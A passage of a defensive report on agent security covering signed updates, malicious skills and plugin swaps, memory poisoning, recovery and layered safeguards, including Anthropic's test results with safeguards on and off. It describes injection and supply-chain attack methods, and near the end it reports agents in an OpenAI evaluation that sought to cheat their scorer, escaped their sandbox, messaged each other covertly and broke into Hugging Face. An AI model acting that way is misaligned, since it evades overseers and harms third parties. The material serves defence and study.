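| System prompt | The company's staff | An edit to a file or a settings page |
| Harness | The vendor or the company's developers | A software release |
| Tools | Each tool's publisher | A new package, or new code on the publisher's server |
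| Skills | Whoever controls the skill's repository | A download, or new text on a page the skill links to |
| Policy | Finance and security staff | An edit to a rule |
| Detectors | The vendor, and staff who set the thresholds | A release or an edit |
| Memory | The agent, and indirectly anyone whose text it reads | A write during ordinary work |

Four of these changes can bypass all of the company's update processes: a write to memory, new code on a tool publisher's server, new text on a page that a skill links to, and a provider's switch to another model. When this happens, the company has no file to check and cannot refuse the change.

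An attacker may also be able to edit a part that should be protected. In August 2026, the security firm Novee presented a flaw in OpenAI's coding agent Codex that let an attacker rewrite AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、Google、OpenAIのコーディングエージェントに重大な脆弱性 認証情報窃取などの恐れ* (2026). The harness used the wrong condition to select which files to make read-only. OpenAI fixed the flaw before Novee published it, but until then an attacker could have changed how the agent behaved without tampering with a software release.

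### How a client checks an update

A signature identifies the publisher of a file, but an old, vulnerable release has a valid signature too. A single signing key is also a single thing to steal. The Update Framework (TUF), a specification that grew out of work begun in 2009, addresses both problems by dividing authority among four roles. Each role has its own keys and signs its own small file of metadata:

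- The root role lists the keys that every role may use, including its own.
- The targets role lists the files that clients may install, with their lengths and hashes.
- The snapshot role lists the current version number of every targets file.
- The timestamp role states which snapshot is the latest, and signs that statement again at short intervals.

A role can require signatures from several keys, and the required number is its threshold. Every metadata file also has a version number and an expiry date. When the accounts agent's harness looks for an update, the client software goes through these steps:

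1. It starts from a root file that came with the original installation and downloads any later ones in order. It accepts version *N* + 1 only if enough of the keys in version *N* and enough of the keys in the new file have signed it.
2. It downloads the timestamp file and checks the signatures, the expiry date and the version number. A lower number than last time is a sign of a rollback attack, in which someone tricks a system into installing an old, vulnerable version.
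3. It downloads the snapshot file and compares it with the hash in the timestamp file. It also checks that no targets file has gone back to a lower version number or disappeared.
4. It downloads the targets file and checks that its version number matches the snapshot.
5. It downloads the new harness and passes it to the installer only if the length and hash match the targets file.

If any check fails, the client stops the update and keeps its current version. The snapshot prevents an attacker from combining a new harness with an old tool package when the publisher never released the two together. The Update Framework's *Security* calls this kind of attack a mix-and-match attack.

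The client must store the previous version number to notice a lower one. According to its documentation on Docs.rs, one Rust client library saves the latest metadata for this purpose but deletes it afterwards unless the developer specifies a permanent folder. This is easy to get wrong with agents, because companies often run them in disposable containers for safety. An agent that starts in a fresh container loses its record of the versions it has seen, so only the expiry dates limit how old a release an attacker can serve.

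Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* describes constant re-signing as the most controversial part of the design, because it addresses a narrow threat. This criticism is fair for a program that changes twice a year but weaker for an agent, because a vendor's fix often reveals the vulnerability to attackers, who can then exploit it against any customer they can keep on the old version.

The framework does not interpret the files it distributes, so the company can use it for more than software. The targets role can delegate part of its authority by file path. For example, the finance director and a security officer might both have to sign everything in the "policy" folder, while a developer signs the system prompt. Someone who stole the developer's key could then change the prompt but not the payment limit in the policy folder.

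#### A stolen timestamp key

The specification recommends keeping all of these keys offline except the timestamp key, which an automated program uses. The timestamp key is therefore the easiest to steal, but a thief can use it only if they also control the download server or the agent's connection to it.

Suppose the vendor's timestamp files expire after a day and its snapshot files after a week. A thief who has the timestamp key can sign a new timestamp every day for the same old snapshot, so the agent finds nothing to install. This freeze attack can last until the snapshot expires, which could take up to a year if the vendor sets the expiry date that far ahead. Without the key, the thief could only replay the last genuine timestamp, for at most a day.

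A thief who has only the timestamp key can't install anything new, because the thief can't sign the new snapshot and targets files that an update requires. An agent that has stored the last snapshot number will also refuse an older snapshot. But the thief can still block updates by signing a timestamp with version number one billion, which makes the agent reject every later genuine timestamp as too old. To recover from this fast-forward attack, the holders of the root keys sign a new root file that lists a different timestamp key. When the agent detects the changed key, it deletes its stored timestamp and snapshot files, including the false version number.

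#### A stolen targets key

The targets keys matter more because they control what the agent may install. If three people each hold one and any two must sign, clients reject anything signed with just one stolen key. The other two people can still publish updates while the root keyholders replace the stolen key.

If each of the three keys independently has a 5 percent chance of being stolen in a year, the chance that a thief gets at least two is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.7 percent. The benefit disappears if all three keys are on the same laptop.

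With two keys, the thief can sign a targets file that lists a malicious harness. The client then checks this file against the current snapshot. If the snapshot contains the hash of the genuine targets file, the check fails unless the thief also has the snapshot and timestamp keys. But the specification makes this hash optional. Without it, a thief who controls the connection could serve the false targets file under the current version number, and the client would accept it. A vendor should always include the hash.

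A threshold does not stop a bad release that two authorised people approve. If a thief obtains enough root keys, the specification advises assuming that attackers have already installed malware and describes safe recovery as nearly impossible.

#### What Uptane adds

Uptane adapts this design to cars, which contain many small computers that need different software. It uses two repositories. The image repository holds all approved releases and signs the metadata for them with offline keys. The director repository uses online keys to sign instructions for which release to install on each computer in a vehicle. The computers send back signed reports of what they are running. A car installs a release only if the metadata from both repositories agree.

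A company with fifty agents could use the same approach. Its director would assign each agent a harness, a model and a policy, and a vendor's repository would hold the signed releases. Someone who stole the director's key could give the accounts agent the wrong signed release, but could not make it run software the vendor never signed. The reports would also show the company which agents had stopped updating, as happens in a freeze attack.

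### Returning to a known-good version

The official guides recommend being able to return to an earlier version of an agent, but a client that refuses old versions seems to make that impossible. The solution is that the framework's version numbers belong to the metadata, not to the software. To go back, the publisher signs new metadata with a higher number that points to the older release:

| Metadata the client receives | Harness it lists | Result |
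|---|---|---|
| Version 41 | 2.4 | The client installs 2.4 |
| Version 42 | 2.5 | The client installs 2.5 |
| Version 41 again, from an attacker | 2.4 | The client refuses, because 41 is lower than 42 |
| Version 43, from the publisher | 2.4 | The client installs 2.4 again |

The harness file is byte-for-byte identical in the last two rows, but in the last row enough holders of the targets keys have decided today that clients should run it. The publisher also has to raise the version numbers in the snapshot and timestamp files.

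Even a signed rollback can reopen a security hole. If release 2.5 closed one, the publisher may do better to build a 2.4.1 that adds only that fix to 2.4. A rollback also requires two key holders to be available at short notice. Some installers refuse any product with a lower version number than the current one, regardless of the metadata. The framework leaves installation to the application, so the company should test a rollback before it needs one.

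### Tools and skills that change after approval

In June 2026, the security firm AIR described how it had built a harmless-looking skill and placed it in popular marketplaces. The skill told the agent to fetch further instructions from a web address. After reviewers approved the skill, AIR changed the content at that address. Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, traced the attack through GitHub records, including the review, and marked which parts of AIR's account he could confirm. Constantin (2026), in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*, reports that the skill passed scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA and that AIR claims it reached 26,000 agents. AIR sells security products and supplied that number itself, but the method works whether or not the number is accurate, because a scanner that checks a link during review can't detect later changes to the linked page.

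Criminals used a similar delay a few weeks later. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* traces a family of skills copied from Paperclip, a popular AI tool. On 5 July 2026 the copies were clean and already collecting installs. On 11 July the attacker added a setup guide with instructions for agents to download and run a program that stole passwords and keys. The main skill files described ordinary tasks and only referred to the guide, which an agent would open when it needed to install Paperclip. By the time the hosting companies removed the skills on 2 August, public counters showed more than 1.7 million installs. That total includes repeated installs and combines several skills that refer to one another, so nobody knows how many people the attack affected.

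The same attacker also published two malicious packages on PyPI, the main public collection of Python software. Defenders spotted one in under two hours and the other within an hour, while the skills stayed up for three weeks. Package registries have had years to develop automatic scanning and recruit volunteer reviewers. *Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the vetting in skill registries as minimal.

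Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* (2026) summarises a paper in which the company Noma Security argues that skills resist this kind of swap better than MCP servers. Skills are usually static files that a user updates by hand, whereas an MCP server set to "latest" fetches new code every time the agent loads it, which is a good reason never to use that setting. But AIR's skill was also a static file, and it still delivered new instructions.

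#### When pinning fails

The usual defence against a swap is pinning, in which a reviewer approves one exact version and the agent installs only that version. Plugins for coding agents often come from git, which stores every version of a program as a commit with a 40-character hash. The marketplace records the hash of the approved commit.

In September 2026, AIR's *Plugin4Shell* showed that four major coding agents did not properly ensure that the plugin code they installed was the approved version. An attacker who controls a plugin's repository can create a branch (a named line of development) and name it after the approved hash. When the agent asks git for that hash, git may return the branch, which contains different code. IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI* explains that the agents never checked which commit they had received. Claude Code, Codex and GitHub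 Copilot had this flaw, and Gemini CLI had a related one.

Automatic updates made the vulnerability worse because Claude Code and Codex repeat the download in the background by default, so the malicious code could reach a plugin installed months earlier. Anthropic and OpenAI fixed their agents. According to Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026), Microsoft had not fixed its agent, and Google had retired Gemini CLI without a fix. GitHub replied that its own site blocks branch names of this kind, but AIR's researchers answered that Copilot also accepts plugins from other sites.

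A client that hashes the files it receives, as in the last step of the framework's procedure, would have detected the substitution. The company should check every file in the accounts agent's skills this way, and reject skills that fetch instructions from elsewhere. It can also store a hash of each tool's description and ask for new approval when the description changes. These checks can't detect a change to the code on someone else's server if the tool's description stays the same, so a remote tool should never have access to the register or the payment batch.

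#### What Ox Security counted

The largest count of such components comes from another vendor. Ox Security analysed 542,207 of them between July and October 2026 for a report called *Plug and Pray*, which Infosecurity Magazine summarises. The components came from the software registries npm and PyPI, from MCP servers and from agent skills. The percentages have several different bases:

| Finding | Share | Base |
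|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection or tool poisoning | 22% | MCP servers that Ox flagged as suspicious |
| Code that runs on installation or import | 16% | MCP servers that Ox flagged |
| Prompt injection or tool poisoning | 26% | Apparently the skills that Ox flagged |
| Owner of the source code could be found | 70% | MCP servers |
| Runs on the publisher's own infrastructure | 67% | Apparently MCP servers |
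| Malicious in the first version Ox observed | 82% | Not stated |

Tool poisoning here means hiding instructions for the agent in a tool's description or output. The 22 percent in the first row is a share of the MCP servers that already looked suspicious, not of all MCP servers, and the summary does not give the number of suspicious servers. The headline total also adds little evidence. The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026) puts the number of MCP servers that Ox indexed at 15,465, which would be about 3 percent of that total if both counts come from the same study.

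*Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) reports that manual review confirmed 76 of 3,984 scanned skills, or 1.9 percent, as malicious. It counts each skill once, however many versions the skill had, so the figure doesn't show how many of the 76 started out clean.

The 82 percent must refer to malicious components, since 82 percent of all components would be about 445,000. If the figure is accurate, comparing versions offers limited protection, because 82 of every 100 malicious components had no clean version to compare with. A company that approved the first version of one of these and then watched carefully for changes would have approved malware.

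But the true share that began as malware may be lower than 82 percent, because the first version Ox observed may not have been the first published. The study ran for about four months, so a tool that turned malicious before July could count as malicious from the start. The email tool postmark-mcp, for instance, had fifteen clean versions before its publisher added a line of code that sent data out, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026). A company needs to examine the first version thoroughly and control later changes, because each check misses attacks that the other can catch.

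### When a genuine update makes the agent worse

The sixteenth version of postmark-mcp also shows that a signature can't prove an update is safe. The update came from the real publisher through the normal channel, so a client that followed every step of the framework would have installed it. An accounts agent that used it to write to suppliers would have broken the company's rule against sending suppliers' data elsewhere.

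An update can cause harm without anyone intending it. In Anthropic's tests, for example, letting Claude Opus 4.8 reason before acting made it more robust in coding tasks but less robust in a browser. A new model may also word its tool calls differently, causing a detector tuned to the old model to raise more false alarms. Or the new model may start putting an account number in a field that the policy does not check.

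#### Regression tests

A regression test runs the same tasks on the old and new versions and looks for anything that has become worse. Mynavi News passes on the advice to check an agent's behaviour after every change to its software, dependencies or default settings. Checking exact rules this way takes little work. The company can replay last month's invoices without releasing any money and list every payment on which the two versions differ. It can also record all outgoing messages during the test, which would have exposed postmark-mcp if the added line was active from the start.

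Testing robustness takes many more runs, because attacks succeed only some of the time. Suppose the old model follows the instructions in 1 percent of malicious emails and the new one in 2 percent. A tester needs about 2,300 attempts on each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting this doubling at the usual 5 percent significance level. Detecting a rise from 1 to 5 percent takes about 280. These numbers assume independent attempts, but successful attacks tend to cluster in a few scenarios, so the tester also needs many different scenarios. A small company can't do this for every release, so it will often detect only large losses of robustness.

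#### Staged release

In a staged release, the new version first handles a small share of the work. If the accounts agent's new version gets 5 percent of 300 daily invoices, it will process 75 in a five-day week. A fault that affects one invoice in 100 has a 53 percent chance of appearing at least once in that time (1 − 0.99^75). For a fault that affects one in ten, the chance is over 99.9 percent.

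This test works for ordinary faults, but it is poor evidence of how the new version handles attacks, because a thief may not send any malicious emails that week. The company can add its own malicious emails to the test share. It can also run the new version, without permission to pay, on every invoice the old one processes and compare the results.

#### Pinned versions and delay

Pinning keeps the tested version in place until the company examines the next one. Even a short wait can help. In March 2026, an attacker put a backdoor into LiteLLM, a package that many agent frameworks use to reach language models. The malicious version was available for three hours, and there were nearly 47,000 downloads in that time. A company that always waits a day before installing new versions would have avoided it, but that rule would not have helped against the Paperclip skills, which were malicious for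 three weeks.

Waiting to update also delays security fixes. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Warn OpenCode Quietly Patched Critical RCE Flaw* describes a vulnerability in the coding agent OpenCode that let a malicious MCP server run code on a developer's Windows machine. OpenCode's makers fixed it on 28 September 2026 without publishing an advisory, and the researchers who found it made it public on 19 October. For those three weeks, a company that had pinned an earlier version had no warning to upgrade, and its vulnerability scanner could not flag the flaw.

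Frequent releases add to the problem. An OWASP foundation survey of 53 agent projects found that seven released updates at least daily. One averaged a release every eight hours, which is too often for anyone to retest the agent each time. A reasonable compromise is to group routine updates, perhaps monthly, and to put security fixes through a short test within a day or two. This depends on vendors announcing which updates are security fixes.

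A patch may also block one attack without fixing the underlying weakness. Elad Meged of Novee reported a series of flaws in the default set-up of Claude Code's automated workflow, and Anthropic fixed each one. In Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026), Meged recalls that he learned from every patch where the boundary of permitted behaviour now lay, and so where to look next. A company should therefore treat a patch as a fix for a particular attack, and keep old attacks in its regression tests together with new variations on them.

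### Recovery after a compromise

Recovery has to happen in a certain order, because an attacker who still has access can undo each repair. After the bank-account fraud, or after a malicious skill has run, staff would take these steps:

1. Stop the agent and save copies of its logs, memory and files. Investigators will need them, and the next steps destroy evidence.
2. Revoke the credentials the agent could reach and issue new ones from a machine the attacker has not touched.
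3. Rebuild the agent on a clean machine from signed releases that predate the attack.
4. Remove false entries from the agent's memory and from the records it can edit.
5. Reverse the agent's actions where possible.
6. Close the gap, test the repair and restore the agent's permissions gradually.

The second step usually covers more than the agent's own keys. The program behind the Paperclip skills searched 127 locations on a Mac or Linux machine for cloud passwords, database logins and other secrets. Zenity Labs advises treating the agent and its host as compromised if the program ran, and replacing every credential within reach if nobody can rule out that it ran. The supplier's email with white text ran no program, so in that case staff could probably limit this step to the agent's own access.

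For the third step, staff need to know when the problem began. The Paperclip skills were clean on 5 July, so a copy from that day would be safe. A copy of AIR's skill from the day it was approved would match the approved hash but would not be safe, because it contains the same link.

#### A false note that survives a clean reinstall

Repairing only an agent's software does not fix poisoned memory. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agent security* that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026, one of which was memory poisoning. Snyk (2026), a security vendor, warns that a malicious skill can persist through an agent's memory.

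Suppose staff follow the first three steps correctly. They install a signed harness on a new machine, confirm every hash and restore the packaging supplier's old account number in the register. Then they reconnect the memory store because it contains two years of useful notes. When the next genuine invoice arrives, the harness gives the model the attacker's note that the supplier has changed banks. A helpful model may well change the register to match the note, which would restart the fraud without another email from the attacker.

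Staff have three ways to clean the memory. They can delete all of it, which is safe but loses the useful notes. They can restore a copy from before the malicious email, if they have one and know the date. Or they can trace the false note's influence, provided the harness has recorded what each session read and wrote:

1. Mark every note written in a session that read the malicious email.
2. Mark every note written in a session that loaded a marked note.
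3. Repeat the second step until it marks nothing new.

If the agent has 400 notes, the first step might mark 12 and the repeats another 30. Staff would set aside those 42 for review and keep the other 358. Most of the 42 will be harmless, because the method marks every note that could have been affected, but reviewing them at one minute each takes only 42 minutes. If the poisoning is old, the method may mark almost every note, and tracing then does little to narrow the review.

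Tracing also misses copies outside the memory store. The agent may have written the false number into a supplier summary or passed it to another agent, and a nightly backup may restore it. After cleaning up, staff should have the agent process an old invoice from the packaging supplier in a test environment and check that it uses the right account and does not change the register.

For the accounts agent, deleting all the notes is the best choice. The contracts contain the payment terms and account numbers, so no important fact would be lost. Deleting all the memories of an assistant that has worked with one person for years would lose more, so its maker has more reason to record where each memory came from.

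#### A payment that nobody can recall

Some of an agent's actions are easier to reverse than others:

| What the misled agent did | How staff can reverse it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Changed an account number | Restore the earlier entry from the register's history | Payments made in the meantime |
| Added a payment to an unreleased batch | Remove it | The real supplier waits longer |
| Paid the thief | Have the bank request the money back | Whatever the thief has already moved |
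| Sent a rival's prices to a supplier | Ask the supplier to delete the email | The supplier's knowledge of the prices |
| Deleted records | Restore a backup | Changes since the last backup |

Backups help only if the agent can't reach them. Help Net Security mentions an incident in which a Replit coding agent, with no attacker involved, deleted a live database with more than 1,200 executive records during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything.

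The payment is the hardest case. Suppose the clerk releases €4,100 to the thief's account at 4:30, the thief moves it elsewhere that evening, and the packaging supplier phones three weeks later to ask for its money. The company still owes the supplier €4,100, so it pays a second time. None of the recovery steps help it get the first payment back. It can only file a police report and perhaps an insurance claim.

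The company therefore has to allow time for recovery before the payment leaves. It could hold the first payment to any new account for five working days, and write to the supplier at the address in the signed contract as soon as the account number changes. In the fraud, the real supplier would then have had a week to object, and staff could have reversed everything by editing two records. The hold has to be in the payment system, where the agent can't shorten it. It delays one payment whenever an honest supplier changes banks, and it fails if the supplier doesn't read the letter. If the supplier doesn't answer, the clerk should withhold the payment and phone, because paying a real supplier late is much easier to put right than paying a thief.

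## Evidence that the elements work together

A company that runs a hardened model, screens incoming emails and holds payments to new accounts expects that a thief must get past all three. The combination gives less protection if the layers fail on the same attacks.

### The argument for layers

The usual case for combining defences has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Each layer stops some attacks.
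2. The layers fail independently, so an attack that gets past one layer is no more likely than any other to get past the next.
3. Multiplying the shares that the individual layers miss therefore gives the share that gets past all of them.

Suppose the accounts-payable agent's model follows the instructions in 10 percent of malicious emails, its detector misses 10 percent, and its payment rules fail to stop 10 percent. If these failures are independent, 0.1 percent of malicious emails (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) result in a payment to the thief.

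Testers can run each layer alone to check that it stops some attacks. To check whether the layers fail independently, they have to run them together, because two layers that each miss 10 percent of attacks may miss the same ones or entirely different ones.

#### When layers share a weakness

Suppose 50 of 1,000 malicious emails read like ordinary business requests, and each of three layers misses 90 percent of those 50 but only about 5.8 percent of the other 950. Tested alone, each layer misses 100 of the 1,000 emails, or 10 percent. Together, the three layers miss about 36 of the 50 ordinary-looking emails (0.9³ is about 0.73) and almost none of the rest. The attacker succeeds about 37 times in 1,000 attempts, instead of the one time expected if the layers' misses were unrelated.

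For two layers that miss shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of attacks, the share that gets past both is

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their failures. With both shares at 10 percent and no correlation, the result is 1 percent. A correlation of 0.3, which is fairly modest, raises it to 3.7 percent.

Layers can also share a weakness because they rely on the same data. In the bank-account fraud, a rule that allows payments only to accounts in the supplier register would not have stopped the payment, because the register already held the thief's account number. The clerk's approval screen took the account number from the same register, so the rule and the clerk would have amounted to only one layer against this attack. A phone call to the number in the signed contract is much closer to an independent layer, because it depends on neither the register nor the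 wording of the email.

#### When the attacker tunes an attack

Average catch rates also hold only if the attacker keeps sending the same mixture of emails. An attacker who notices that ordinary-looking requests work best will send only those. In the example, 73 percent of them get past all three layers, even though each layer's tested catch rate is 90 percent.

The attacker may not need to beat all the layers at once. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites research in which attacks optimised separately against a model and its guard together bypassed both. Suppose each of three layers can be defeated by one in ten candidate phrases. An attacker who can see only whether the whole attack worked needs about 1,000 attempts on average. If the attacker can tell which layer stopped each attempt, they can find the three phrases separately in about 30 attempts and then put them in the same email.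 This works only if the phrases don't interfere with one another, but it is still a good reason for the accounts agent not to tell senders which check rejected a message.

Layers can still help when their failures are closely related. As long as adding a layer doesn't weaken another, the share of attacks that gets past all the layers can't be larger than the share that gets past the best one. In the example, the combined share could therefore be anywhere up to 10 percent, and only testing the layers together can narrow that range.

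### Anthropic's tests with safeguards on and off

Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.8 with and without added safeguards and published the results in the model's system card on 28 May 2026. The July card for Claude Opus 5 repeats the comparison. The main safeguard is a set of probes that inspect tool results before the model acts on them. For the browser test in July, Anthropic used auto mode, which adds the classifier that evaluates tool calls.

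In the browser test, professional attackers looked for injections that worked on Claude Opus 4.7, adjusting them as they went. Anthropic then tried the attacks on its other models in 129 simulated web environments, ten times in each. To test coding and computer use, Anthropic ran Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that combines search, reinforcement learning and suggestions from people. Shade made 200 attempts in each scenario.

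The table gives results with the models' reasoning switched on.

| Setting and model | Attempts that succeeded, without safeguards | With safeguards | Scenarios with a success, without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser, Opus 4.8 (May) | 31.5% | 0.5% | 81 of 129 | 5 of 129 |
| Browser, Opus 4.8 (July, auto mode) | 31.5% | 0.08% | 81 of 129 | 1 of 129 |
| Browser, Opus 5 (auto mode) | 3.70% | 0% | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
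| Coding, Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 2.09% | 23 of 40 | 15 of 40 |
| Coding, Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.18% | 13 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Computer use, Opus 4.8 | 7.14% | 5.11% | 7 of 14 | 8 of 14 |
| Computer use, Opus 5 | 0.54% | 0.25% | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |

The safeguards made a large difference in the browser but very little in computer use. Anthropic found no statistically significant change in the number of computer-use scenarios in which Opus 4.8 failed. The number rose from seven to eight because one attack succeeded in 200 attempts.

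Attack success rates per attempt can make safeguards look better than they are against a persistent attacker. In coding, the probes cut this rate for Opus 4.8 by 70 percent but protected only 8 of the 23 scenarios in which attacks had succeeded. For the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its reasoning off, the safeguards cut the rate from 45.3 to 8.7 percent, but Shade still succeeded at least once in all 40 scenarios. For the accounts agent, such a safeguard would not keep out a patient thief, but it would force the thief to send more emails, which gives staff more chances to notice.

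Attackers succeeded in none of the 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of the situations Opus 5 encounters, the true attack success rate could still be as high as about 2.3 percent, at 95 percent confidence (0.977^129 is about 5 percent). The scenarios aren't a random sample, so the real uncertainty is larger.

For Opus 4.8, successful attempts fell from about six in May to one in July. Auto mode's classifier may explain this improvement, but Anthropic does not report results for the classifier alone and may have changed the probes in the meantime.

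#### Whether the measured risks multiply

The coding results allow a rough test of whether the probes' effect is independent of the model they protect. With the probes on, attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded 30 percent as often as without them (2.09 divided by 7.03). If the effect is independent, the same ratio should hold for other models.

| Model, coding tests | Without probes | Predicted with probes | Observed with probes |
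|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.17% | 0.18% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 0.09% | 0.09% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 0.13% | 0.41% |

For the first two models, the risks multiply almost exactly. For Mythos 5, about 33 of 8,000 attempts succeeded with the probes on, compared with a predicted 11. Successes tend to cluster in a few scenarios, so chance may explain some of the gap.

The same calculation gives far too low an estimate for the browser test in May. Without safeguards, attacks on Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 5.9 percent of attempts. Applying the ratio for Opus 4.8 predicts a rate of about 0.09 percent with safeguards, but the observed rate was 2.4 percent. Mythos Preview was therefore much more robust than Opus 4.8 on its own but less robust once Anthropic added the safeguards. This is probably because the probes read a model's internal representations, so each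 model needs its own probes, and some work better than others. Whatever the cause, a company can't assume that the best model and the best detector from separate rankings make the best pair.

The attackers' preparation also makes the defences more likely to fail independently of each other. Anthropic describes attackers that practised on earlier models or on the test scenarios, not attackers tuned to beat the probes and the classifier together. An attack that wasn't designed to evade a probe may get past it or be caught largely by luck. An attacker who knew about the probe would look for texts that defeat both the probe and the model.

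Anthropic states that auto mode's two layers "fail independently" because the probes check incoming data and the classifier checks outgoing actions. Checking at different points makes independence more plausible but doesn't guarantee it. For example, if a clerk has asked the accounts agent to update supplier details, that broad request weakens both layers. An email with a new account number contains nothing suspicious for the probes to detect, and the resulting register edit looks to the classifier like something the clerk requested. The published results don't show how often the classifier also misses attacks that the probes miss.

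People attacked Opus 4.8 directly for a week in May, in a prize competition with 12 scenarios. Anthropic switched off its product safeguards to measure the model itself, so the contestants did not attack the complete system.

#### What a developer's test can show

Anthropic can run the same closed model with and without probes, which outsiders can't do without access to the model's activations. Its results are good evidence that the safeguards stop many realistic attacks on its own products, but weaker evidence of how another company's agent would fare. Anthropic built the browser test, worked with Gray Swan to train the coding attacker, and has a commercial interest in the outcome.

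The comparisons also don't report how many ordinary tasks the agent completed with the safeguards on or what the safeguards cost, both of which a buyer needs to know. Anthropic acknowledges a trade-off between resisting attacks and avoiding false positives. With safeguards on, Opus 4.8 resisted coding attacks slightly less well than Opus 4.7, but Anthropic believes the new model balances the two better.

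The effect of the safeguards varied considerably between browser, coding and computer use, and none of these settings matches an agent that reads supplier emails and edits a register through tools. The company would therefore have to run its own test with and without the safeguards.

### What independent experiments add

Several independent researchers, who have no interest in selling the defences they test, have reported the loss of useful work as well as the gain in security. Garby and colleagues measured both by switching CaMeL's policy checks on and off. Ma and colleagues tested filters and enforced permissions against the same adaptive attacker, but only one defence at a time, so their results can't show how many attacks would get past the two combined.

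A different approach is to have a program search for good combinations. Yue, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRAS*, argue that designers can't choose the structure of a multi-agent system and its safeguards separately. Their software proposes which agents pass messages to which others, and where the system should filter, check or refine an answer. It runs each proposal and gives it the score

*R* = α*u* + ρ*r*ₑ + η*r*ᵢ − β*c*

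Here *u* is 1 if the system completes the task and 0 if it doesn't, and *c* is the cost. The two robustness terms, *r*ₑ for outside attacks and *r*ᵢ for internal failures, start at 1 and shrink by a fixed proportion with every problem a monitor finds. With a 20 percent penalty, three problems reduce a term to 0.8³, or about 0.51. The other letters set how much each part counts. The software then learns to propose designs with high scores.

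Yue and colleagues report that their designs outperformed 11 alternatives on four datasets, both with and without attacks. Other tests could usefully copy their score, which combines security and useful work and subtracts the cost. But a language model does the auditing, so an attack that deceives it can improve the score. The safeguards are also mostly prompts and message routes, so the experiment doesn't test a hardened model, a trained detector and enforced permissions together in one agent.

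None of these experiments, including Anthropic's, tests all four elements in one system. They vary the model, the detector or the permissions, but leave out verification and updates. An email with hidden instructions would barely test those two elements, because it doesn't tamper with weights or deliver an old release. A complete test would also need attacks such as a swapped tool, a stolen signing key and a poisoned note that survives a reinstallation. It would also measure how long staff take to notice the attack and return to normal work.

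Such a test would be large. Switching four elements on and off gives 16 combinations. Testing each combination in 40 scenarios, with 200 attempts per scenario, as in Anthropic's coding test, would take 128,000 runs, not counting recovery exercises. Researchers could begin with fewer combinations, for example by removing one element at a time from the complete system. This would show what each element adds when the others are present, which a company needs to know when deciding whether to pay for another layer.

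### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

A real incident tests all the elements together, including the people who respond to alarms. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing an internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, an evaluation of how well models can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. Agents running on these models escaped from the test environment, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They gained access to production systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

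No outside attacker directed the agents. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that many had been given tasks that were accidentally impossible and had started looking for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. They seem to have been looking mainly for information about how the program scoring their work operated.

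The incident was therefore not prompt injection. It is still relevant to the accounts agent, because detection, recovery and limits on authority have to work whether a stranger's email or the model's own reasoning leads to the harmful action.

#### Which protections were absent and which failed

OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full capabilities, so it deliberately ran the agents without some of the protections it uses in its products, including classifiers, system prompts and automatic review. Containing the agents therefore depended mostly on the isolation of the test environment.

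That isolation depended on an internal service that supplied software packages. OpenAI had installed it so that agents wouldn't need to contact public package sites. But the service could make outside connections, and the agents shared a credential for it and could write to it. Agents exploited previously unknown flaws in the service to reach the internet. They also left one another messages on the service, which didn't require exploiting any flaws.

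One service was thus part of both the barrier between the agents and the internet and the barrier between the agents themselves. A designer who multiplied the barriers' failure rates, as if they were independent, would have greatly underestimated the risk. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* identifies three broken principles: complete mediation, because the service made connections that nobody had authorised; secure information flow, because agents could communicate through it; and least privilege, because access meant for fetching packages let the agents do much more.

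#### The warnings before the breach

OpenAI's monitoring raised alarms before the attack on Hugging Face began. The sequence, as OpenAI reconstructed it, shows how little the alarms achieved:

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May | One tried to reach the internet through the package service and failed | No response reported |
| By 26 May | Some reached the internet and were exchanging messages | An internal team saw some of this around the same time |
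| 27 June | A scan of the internal network set off an alert | Staff traced it to ExploitGym, but on-call responders advised that it need not stop |
| 5 July | The overloaded service had failed the night before, which led to another alert | Staff found that agents had administrator access, took the service offline and revoked credentials |
| 7 July | Evaluations restarted after two days of fixes | OpenAI had reported the flaw to the service's maker |
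| 8 July | Agents found a new way to communicate and reach the internet | No response until 19 July |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some of the signals could have led to an earlier response. It adds that the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise in early July how significant the agents' communication was.

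The alert on 27 June was correct but was followed by a wrong decision, so it counts as a miss when calculating layered risk. If a detector catches 90 percent of attacks but staff stop the agent after only half of the correct alerts, together they stop 45 percent of attacks. Improving the detector to 99 percent would raise this to just under 50 percent, while stopping the agent after every correct alert would raise it to 90 percent.

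#### How OpenAI found and contained the breach

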